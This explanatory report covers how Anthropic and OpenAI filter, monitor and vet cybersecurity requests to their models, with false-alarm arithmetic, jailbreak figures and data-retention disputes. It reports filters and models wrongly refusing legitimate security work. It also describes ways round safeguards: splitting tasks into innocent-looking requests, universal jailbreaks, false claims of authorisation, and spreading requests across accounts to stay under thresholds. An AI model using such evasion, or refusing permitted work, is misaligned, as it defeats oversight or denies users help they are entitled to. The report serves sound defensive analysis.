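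The company shows the effect of different access levels with a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw. For an ordinary user, either the system flags the chat or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether the affected version is installed. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 builds the demonstration and a vulnerable server to try it on. If the user asks for a test against a live system, GPT-5.5 declines even with vetted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

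OpenAI still blocks vetted users from using GPT-5.5 for credential theft, stealth, malware deployment, exploiting other people's systems, and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in).

Anthropic and OpenAI treat the most dangerous requests from ordinary users much the same way, since neither wants to give them a working exploit. They differ on persistence. Anthropic classes it as high-risk dual use, so approved testers may be able to get help with it, while OpenAI blocks it at the standard vetted level. Anthropic also states that any user may look for flaws in their own source code, whereas OpenAI lists identifying vulnerabilities among the jobs that vetting makes easier. When Fable blocks a cyber request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. OpenAI wrote its rules for GPT-5.5 and may have changed them for the GPT-6 models.

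In GitHub Copilot, the answer to a security question may therefore depend on which company's model the programmer has picked.

### One flaw, three people

Suppose a flaw becomes public in a component that the invoicing firm uses on its website. A developer at the firm asks an assistant whether the site is affected and how to fix it. Anthropic classes this request as benign, and OpenAI's default model offers similar help. The developer may then want to check that the attack fails against the repaired site. That test requires a working exploit, so asking for help with it is high-risk dual use, even though the developer's purpose hasn't changed.

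The firm also hires an outside tester and signs a contract that lists the systems the tester may attack. The work is legitimate, but Fable blocks it because it cannot confirm the contract. Joining Anthropic's verification programme would not be enough, because that access covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A company that tests its clients' systems has to apply separately for each service it offers. With OpenAI, a vetted tester could get a demonstration to run in a controlled environment but would need GPT-5.5-Cyber to try it on the client's live site.

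Then a stranger asks how to get into the same website. Under both companies' rules, the assistant should refuse if the stranger admits that the site belongs to someone else, but the stranger could just as easily claim to be the tester.

Many companies run bug bounties, which give outsiders permission to look for flaws and pay them to report what they find. Anthropic also classes this work as high-risk dual use, so honest bounty hunters who use Fable are blocked as well as attackers.

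### Judging the request or the person

The main argument for judging requests by their content is that the content is already available, since the assistant has to process a request to answer it. A rule about content also applies to everyone without requiring identity documents, and it still works after a criminal steals an approved account.

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out in June 2026 that its content rules blocked too many legitimate users. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to the weaker model, and suspected that the filter was reacting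 to keywords. These are individual complaints about the first version, and Anthropic has reduced blocks since, but they show that a cautious rule can obstruct researchers doing legitimate security work.

Content rules can miss harmful work too. Outside testers hired by Anthropic found that they could sometimes divide a harmful task into requests that each looked acceptable.

Checking who is asking gives an assistant information that the text of a request leaves out. The assistant can then help a hired security tester and refuse a stranger who sends the same message. This makes identity a better basis than the text for decisions about high-risk dual-use requests, where only permission separates acceptable use from misuse. Checking identity doesn't help with ransomware requests, and Anthropic's ordinary usage policy still applies in full to the people it has vetted.

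A user's claim in chat to be authorised is not enough, however. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The check has to happen outside the conversation. Even then, it confirms a user's identity more reliably than a particular client's consent to a particular test, so an approved tester can still attack the wrong company, by mistake or on purpose.

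Identity checks also shut out some legitimate users. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it cannot confirm, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers an organisation's legal environment, so a competent security team could be denied access because of its country's laws. Individuals can apply only for the programme's Defense tier, so a freelance tester with a valid contract from the invoicing firm would not qualify for the Red Team tier, which Anthropic reserves for organisations.

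## How do the filters work, and how often do they fail?

Developers use software to enforce their rules about which security requests to refuse, because the rules have to work on traffic that nobody reads. They train the model to refuse and run classifiers over requests and answers. OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. When one of these layers flags something, the product can block the request, delay it or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic accepts that no single layer is perfect and relies on attackers having to get past several.

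### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training happens before release. Broadly, the developer gives the model harmful and harmless requests, grades its responses, and adjusts it to make better-graded behaviour more likely. For agents, the grading has to cover actions as well as words, because an agent can do damage by running a command during an ordinary-looking job. For this reason, OpenAI has included simulated multi-step jobs in its training since GPT-5.5.

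OpenAI also trains its models against other models, such as GPT-Red, that search for prompts to get past the defences. To measure the result, OpenAI collected cyber jailbreak prompts from such automated attackers and counted how often each model refused.

| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
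| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

OpenAI designed the prompts to beat its earlier models, which makes the newer ones look better by comparison. To check that the newer models could also resist attacks they had not been trained on, it took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. Astra still failed on about one prompt in twelve. This rate is for the model alone, and a Copilot user would also have to get past the outer filters. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

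Astra also has a stricter setting that OpenAI can switch on for accounts that look risky. The model then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

The reason to add classifiers is that a second system with different training may catch a prompt that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

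OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter. A fast classifier first checks whether a message is about cybersecurity or biology. Most messages to an office assistant presumably aren't, so they skip the second stage. Flagged messages go to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which determines what kind of threat, if any, the response poses and blocks it if the risk is high. GPT-6 Astra uses the same design.

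The filter checks both prompts and answers because either can look harmless without the other. A request to "finish this function" reveals little about the code's purpose, but the finished function may be part of an exploit.

On OpenAI's test set for GPT-5.6, the whole system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples, compared with 94.8% in biology. The cyber rate is probably lower because code for an attack looks much like other code. OpenAI filled the set with hard cases, including borderline requests from real traffic and conversations that its investigators particularly wanted to catch, so the system could miss a smaller share of real attacks than it did of these examples. It could also miss a larger share, because real attackers adapt to the filter.

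### Reading the model's internal activity

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the large set of numbers it computes for each token as it writes. If a classifier finds a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The answer then either resumes or ends.

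A classifier that reads the model's activations is useful because disguising a request changes its wording more easily than it changes what the model has to work out to answer. It can also act before the user has the whole answer. But activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune a new classifier for each one. It built them for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not for Luna, the smallest of the family. OpenAI says GPT-6 Luna has the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna, so it appears to lack this layer too. A programmer who picks the cheapest model may therefore be using one with fewer filters, though that model would also be less capable if misused.

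### Which layers a platform operator can add

A platform operator that reaches a model through the developer's servers cannot retrain it or see its activations, so it depends on the developer for refusal training and activation classifiers. GitHub and Microsoft host the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code themselves and could in principle add both.

Operators can run their own classifiers on requests and answers, as GitHub does with its content filters. They can also build their own fallback, since they already control which model receives each prompt. These safeguards add to the developer's filters and cannot loosen them.

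An operator's setup can, however, trigger the developer's filters by mistake. An embedded assistant sends the model much more than the user's words, including standing instructions and descriptions of the connected tools. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, recounts how one user investigated why Fable 5 kept switching models in Claude Code and concluded that the classifier was reacting to this standing text. One connected tool's name referred to the global burden of disease, which apparently triggered the biology filter because it resembled epidemiology. This is a second-hand account of one user's setup, but it suggests a problem that a platform operator could find and fix more easily than its customers could.

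### Block, delay or fall back

Blocking is the simplest and most disruptive response to a flag. In April 2026, Claude Code users who triggered a new cyber filter got an error message. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the filter could also reject a harmless follow-up because of something earlier in the conversation, and the user then had to restart the session.

Some filters only delay an answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, some answers take longer because an automated check has to finish first. A notice about the delay doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. If the content never appears, OpenAI suggests narrowing the request to its defensive purpose, and users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake can send the details to its support team. A pause of a few seconds would be irritating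 in a code editor that completes each line as the programmer types, but hardly noticeable in a cloud agent working through a long task.

Fallback gives the user an answer from a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of the Codex coding agent, describes an early version that rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. At first the checks applied to whole accounts, and a programmer who lost the newer model had to join the trusted access programme to get it back. OpenAI planned to check single requests instead in most cases. For GPT-5.6, it let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic made the switch automatic in Fable 5, which notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

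Having a weaker model answer flagged requests reduces the harm from a filter's mistakes. An honest programmer who is flagged still gets help from a good model, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model can and will do. This works as long as the weaker model is less dangerous, which developers will have to keep checking as they replace older models with better ones.

It also matters that users know when a weaker model has written their code, because otherwise they may not check it carefully enough. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard on a different subject, research into building frontier AI models. After complaints, Anthropic made it visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". That safeguard now also triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

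### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. If the developer blocks only requests that look clearly harmful, some harmful requests that look mild will get through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower and knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass.

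For example, a filter with a narrow margin would allow the volunteer's request to check the village hall's booking form, but one with a wide margin might not.

The margin also gives the developer some room for error. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may unlock only content within the margin, which would do little harm.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter flags are harmless. As an invented example, suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

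| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| All flagged requests | 10,094 | about 1,095 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Suppose a filter screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and misses five of the harmful ones at each false-alarm rate considered here. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Cutting that rate to 0.1% prevents about 9,000 false alarms and makes each flag roughly nine times as likely to be correct, but more than 90% of flags are still wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

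The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI uses two stages. Suppose a second, independent check looks only at the 10,094 flagged requests, again catching 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would block about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the blocked requests would be harmful. However, about ten harmful requests would get through instead of five. In practice the gain is smaller, because two checks tend to get the same confusing requests wrong.

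The share of requests that are harmful also explains the stricter setting for risky accounts. If one request in 100 from those accounts were harmful, instead of one in 10,000, about 49% of the original filter's flags would be correct.

A 1% false-alarm rate is realistic for at least some systems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm just after responding. With false alarms allowed on 1% of conversations, Fable 5 flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes, and they cover every kind of misuse, not only cyberattacks. Because the assessment comes after the response, it is more useful for finding misuse than for stopping a particular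 response.

### What the published rates show

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped real misuse, so people are wrong to repeat it as a 5% false-alarm rate.

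The 5% figure is also a share of sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and flags were spread randomly across them, fallback in 5% of sessions would mean flags on only about 0.26% of requests. In practice, flags cluster on certain subjects, so most users may never see one while a security team sees them throughout the day.

False positives can cluster heavily by subject, as they did in an informal test of Fable 5's biology filter. A user called seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, and the filter blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had expected many false positives in biology and had accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The test did not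 cover the cyber filter, but an average false-positive rate for that filter could hide similar clustering.

For later models, Anthropic mostly gives comparisons between models. Fable 5.1 had a wide safety margin because of its greater cyber capabilities. According to Anthropic, it produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its filters were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, close to the 60% fall in cyber blocks. In the illustrative case above, a 55% cut in flags with no loss of detection would leave about 4,540 flags. Users would be wrongly flagged much less often, but only 95 of the remaining flags, or 2%, would be correct.

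False alarms also make the model less useful. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, compares two scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's terminal. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards, while the same model with the looser safeguards of Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. If the safeguards account for the whole gap, the public version fails about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could complete with the looser safeguards.

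OpenAI's figures don't show how often its safeguards block programmers with ordinary questions. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but "potentially harmful" can include much legitimate work. The high refusal rates for the GPT-6 models come from jailbreak prompts. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they could interrupt long-running agents or work with no obvious connection to security.

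### What security researchers say

Complaints about the filters began before Fable. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something such as saving a change to a repository. The filter blocked the question. The error message included a link to Anthropic's verification form and a suggestion to switch to an older model.

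Anthropic approved Helton's application within days, on the understanding that ransomware remained off limits. Helton then found that Opus 4.7 would write ransomware anyway, although the safeguards had blocked a harmless question before Helton was verified. This is one person's experience with an older model, but it shows that a filter can block harmless requests while allowing prohibited ones.

Tim Becker, a security researcher whose exploit-development sessions stopped working in the same month, argued that the filters were aimed at the wrong people. According to PiunikaWeb, he thought serious attackers host their own models and wouldn't waste a valuable exploit by discussing it with Anthropic's. That is surely true of some attackers, but the extortionist and the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 both used Claude Code, and the espionage group appears to have had state backing.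 Attackers use commercial models when those models are better or more convenient.

After Fable 5 came out, a practitioner told SecurityBrief, a trade publication, that legitimate security prompts had triggered the guardrails significantly more often than Anthropic's 5% figure. The triggers included basic defensive terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued flaw. The two accounts are compatible because the practitioner was testing security prompts, while Anthropic's figure was an average over all users.

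Anthropic has repeatedly replied that it set the filters cautiously in order to release the model and would narrow them later. However, the classifier it retrained before bringing Fable 5 back in July flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The comparisons for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggest that the company has since narrowed the filters, but these comparisons come from Anthropic, and the people who complained in June may still find the filters too sensitive for their work.

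### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A false alarm wastes an honest user's time. A filter can also miss a harmful request, either by accident or because of a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

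Universal jailbreaks matter most because an attack takes many steps. OpenAI believes a model has to work through dozens or hundreds of turns to give an attacker serious help. Suppose, again for illustration, that a filter misses one harmful step in five and that each miss is independent. An attacker would then get ten steps in a row past it about once in ten million attempts. With a universal jailbreak, the misses are no longer independent. The method that gets the first step through also works on the rest, so a filter that catches four in five harmful steps on average no longer offers much protection.

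This is why developers work so hard to find universal jailbreaks before attackers do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search for them automatically. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as its normal 83.6%, so the jailbreak did not make the model less useful to an attacker. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

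That zero applies to only one attack. UK AISI had unusual access to the same model's safeguards, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, and expected that more would be found.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are better. OpenAI reports that known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Its own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The testers could see how different stages of the filter responded, which ordinary attackers can't, but real attackers are more numerous and have no deadline.

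The Hacker News reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 and got no help with harmful cyber requests. The test used only single messages, so it did not cover longer conversations, where an attacker can adjust to each refusal. Developers are also most likely to have prepared for techniques that are already public. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no reported universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and it later found no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1. The company still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

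### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments need a shared definition of a "critical" jailbreak. Security specialists already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate ordinary software flaws, but they had no equivalent for jailbreaks. In summer 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

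The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

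The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak had exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was likely soon.

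Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find that flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but it rates CJS-0 today because the gain is zero.

This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it means a rating can go out of date. It falls as other tools improve and rises if somebody publishes a technique that had been secret. It also depends on a judgement about what other tools can do. The developer of the jailbroken model will often make that judgement first, and it has an interest in a low score. On Anthropic's account, the report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June would probably have rated near the bottom. A government that disagreed about what other models could do would have rated the same evidence differently.

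The scale was not yet an industry standard in September 2026. On September 1, OpenAI said it was still working with industry partners to define a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic's use of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1 matches the name of the draft's top level, but one developer using its own term doesn't show that companies and governments agree on how to score jailbreaks.

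## What does monitoring catch, and what data does it need?

Monitoring can search days or weeks of activity for patterns that no single message contains. It can take longer than a filter, which has to return a result while the user waits.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an example OpenAI gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator could ask any of these questions in ordinary work, so there is little reason for a filter to block any one of them, but together they could be preparation for an intrusion.

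Repetition can also reveal an attacker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Each prompt may look like a badly worded question on its own, but honest users have little reason to send hundreds of variations of the same one.

### From a flag to a ban

Paying people to read all this traffic would cost too much, so software reviews it first. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, which condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together for signs of account misuse. Anthropic's investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity, compare their findings with industry reports and watch hacker forums. The company may then warn the user or close the account.

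Monitoring can catch attackers too late to protect their first victims. In 2025, Anthropic stopped an extortionist and an espionage group only after they had attacked organisations.

Stolen accounts are even harder to catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests came from a legitimate customer's account, so a ban would have punished a victim. Detecting the theft requires knowing what that customer's traffic normally looks like.

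### Ten thousand users and one abuser

When a programmer uses Copilot, OpenAI or Anthropic can't tell that programmer from any other Copilot user unless GitHub adds a user identifier to the request. GitHub knows whose account it is, but it may not know what the model developer's classifiers flagged, or why. GitHub and the model developer can therefore each miss a pattern that would be obvious if they shared what they know.

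A safety identifier, a pseudonymous code that the platform sends with each request, partly solves this. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, a stable code for each user, such as a hash (a scrambled version) of an email address. This lets OpenAI link one person's requests without learning the person's name. In return, the platform can have OpenAI send warnings about an identifier to the platform's investigators, who can look up the account behind it.

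The code can also pass through a longer chain of companies. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that sends requests from other companies' products to many models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards the code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, even when OpenAI's or Anthropic's model runs on another company's cloud.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 users who each send 200 requests a month. One user is an abuser, and 20 of that user's requests are harmful. The developer's filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over the month, it flags about 20,000 of the 2 million requests. About 21 of the flagged requests come from the abuser, while a typical honest user has two.

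The abuser's flags are 0.1% of the total, too few for anyone to notice without identifiers. Identifiers let the developer count flags per user and investigate anyone with ten or more. The abuser would almost certainly reach ten, while random false alarms would bring an honest user to ten less than once a month on average.

Identifiers also determine who loses access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rule for companies that use its API to build models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity into their own products. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds and the company has not sent identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. If it has, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The suspension appears to last seven days unless OpenAI support lifts it sooner.

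| | No identifiers | One identifier per user |
|---|---|---|
| Flags OpenAI can count | About 20,000 for the platform | About 21 for the abuser, 2 for a typical user |
| Who may lose access | All 10,000 users | The abuser |
| Honest use lost in seven days | About 70,000 user-days | None |

If a small company's product depends on one OpenAI model, a single bad user could shut the product down for a week. A platform that offers other models could keep running during a suspension, and a partner as large as GitHub may have negotiated different terms.

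Identifiers work only as well as the platform's control over its accounts. If the abuser spread the same 20 harmful requests over ten busy accounts, each account would collect about four flags and stay below the threshold. OpenAI therefore tells platforms to stop blocked users from registering again. The platform can do this better than the developer because it may have payment details and network addresses that the developer never receives. It is also the only company that can see both halves of a job if a user sends one half to Claude and the other to GPT.

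The example also overstates how well the threshold works, because real false alarms cluster among certain users. If 50 of the honest users do security work and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their requests, each of them will have about 20 flags a month, and someone will have to work out which of 51 people is the attacker.

More elaborate counts, such as the number of techniques an attacker uses, may not help much. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled of the banned attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The dangerous attackers differed more in how they had connected the steps of an attack so that a model could carry them out with little human help. An investigator needs to see the requests to discover this, so someone must have kept them.

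### Fable 5's 30 days

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can use zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs. Anthropic also offered zero data retention, but excluded Fable 5 from it when it released the model on 9 June 2026.

GitHub (2026) told Copilot customers that Anthropic would store Fable 5 prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. GitHub left the model off for business and enterprise customers until an administrator accepted the storage, and later did the same with Fable 5.2. A notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)* shows that Microsoft also left the model off by default in its office product and made Anthropic's retention a condition of use.

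On 10 June, Reuters cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the new data retention rules. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains the worry that an investigation of flagged material might expose customer data or company secrets to a rival.

Other large companies objected on contractual grounds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a market research firm's analysis, pointed out that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. Customers could avoid the requirement only by using another model.

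Anthropic describes the 30-day retention period as a minimum. It stores material longer if the material is under a safety investigation or the law requires it, and Windows Central reports that it can keep flagged content for up to two years. Since most flags are false alarms, some of the content it keeps longest probably comes from honest users, and security teams are especially likely to be among them.

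### The privacy objection and the reply

Some customers cannot simply agree to let another company hold their text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports. Storing another copy of the text also adds a risk of leaks, even if the copy is well guarded.

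Anthropic replies that the most sophisticated misuse spans multiple sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and discarding it immediately is not enough. It adds that, by default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic does not train on the data.

In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company said it expected retention to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". A company rarely risks losing customers to competitors without a reason, so the security argument was probably sincere. But the argument proves only that someone has to keep the records for a while, not that the developer has to do it.

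Ten weeks after Fable 5's launch, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) addressed that point. It previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

### What zero retention still allows

Real-time filters still work under zero data retention because the developer's systems analyse the text before discarding it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. To make up for the missing history, OpenAI applies extra blocks to individual requests from zero-retention customers.

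It also continues to count suspicious activity towards its thresholds for these customers, and can suspend a user or the whole organisation. To do this, it must keep some record of the flags for longer than it keeps the text. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask exactly what "zero" covers, including whether it covers metadata and safety signals.

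The developer can no longer search past prompts, so if it learns of a new jailbreak on Friday, it cannot check whether anyone used it on Monday. It may know that 51 users of the invented platform each have about 20 flags, but without text to read, it cannot tell the attacker from the security staff.

OpenAI can deny a particular customer zero data retention on a model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, and its staff may then review flagged content. However, it must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would also warn a customer who is misusing the model.

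### Records in the customer's hands

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. The customer stores prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. GitHub passed this exemption on to approved Copilot enterprises until the end of 2026. After that, they will need EFS to keep using those models. Everyone else stays on the default terms.

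According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), EFS has been in public beta since late November. When the system finds a likely threat, it opens a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring tools. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up in its own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays within the provider's environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's model-hosting service, was not yet available.

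| Arrangement | Who keeps the text | Can software link sessions? | Who can read flagged text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | The developer or cloud host | Yes | The developer's approved reviewers |
| Zero retention alone | The customer, if it keeps its own records | Only through counts of flags | The customer, from any such records |
| Anthropic's EFS | The customer | Yes | The customer |
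| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer |

The last two arrangements differ in what the developer learns. OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to restrict a customer. Under EFS, as Anthropic describes it, the customer is responsible for responding to alerts. That suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its task, provided the bank has people to deal with the alerts. It is little use if the people receiving the alerts are the attackers. Both companies offer these arrangements only to organisations they consider eligible, which reduces but does not remove that risk.

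Customer-held records also make it harder to connect one victim with another. If an attacker used keys stolen from five companies, each company's storage would hold part of the evidence, and the developer could not read the five parts together without the companies' help.

### Who tells whom

Attackers use many companies' products, so a ban by one developer may only send them to another. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It doesn't name the recipients in its September report, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly Anthropic shares its warnings or whether rival developers receive them.

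Published findings reach more people. Unlike Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, the September report includes technical traces that other security teams can search for on their own networks. The report also shows why evidence from several companies is useful. Anthropic could observe an attack being prepared, and the report describes how a group linked to Russian espionage used Claude to build and run its tools. Microsoft had already given defenders another account of the attack in July, which described how the group reached hotel guests.

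Anthropic shares some findings to improve common reference works. It gave Verizon results for its annual report on data breaches, and it is in discussions with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that runs the stages of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. As a result, the 2025 espionage campaign had a technique count similar to that of many medium-risk cases, although Anthropic's own scoring gave it the maximum risk.

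### What the ban figures show

The most detailed public figures cover 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

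These figures are good evidence that attackers use commercial models for more than drafting emails, but they don't show how many attackers there are. The 832 accounts are only the banned ones with enough detail for a thorough study, and one person may have had several. A group chosen this way probably overrepresents people who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them. The rise in risk could reflect more dangerous attackers, better detection of them, or both.

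A developer can't tell from a ban count what share of misuse its monitoring catches, because the total amount of misuse is unknown. If bans doubled, misuse might have doubled, or the monitoring might have improved while misuse stayed the same. To estimate how much misuse the monitoring misses, the developer would need an independent check, such as planting test attacks in its own traffic or comparing its bans with intrusions that victims reported.

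In its September report, Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they are not evidence of what most abusers do. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period to August 2026. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been publicly available for only part of the summer, and attackers may have preferred models with weaker filters and no mandatory data storage.

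## Who gets fewer restrictions, and how are they vetted?

Model developers keep strict filters for the public and relax them for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. They aim to sort users beforehand, whereas monitoring finds abusers after they have started. OpenAI calls this approach trusted access, and Anthropic's version is the Cyber Verification Program.

Vetting applicants is only useful if unvetted users can't get a working exploit from the public model. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, so security professionals need a way past them.

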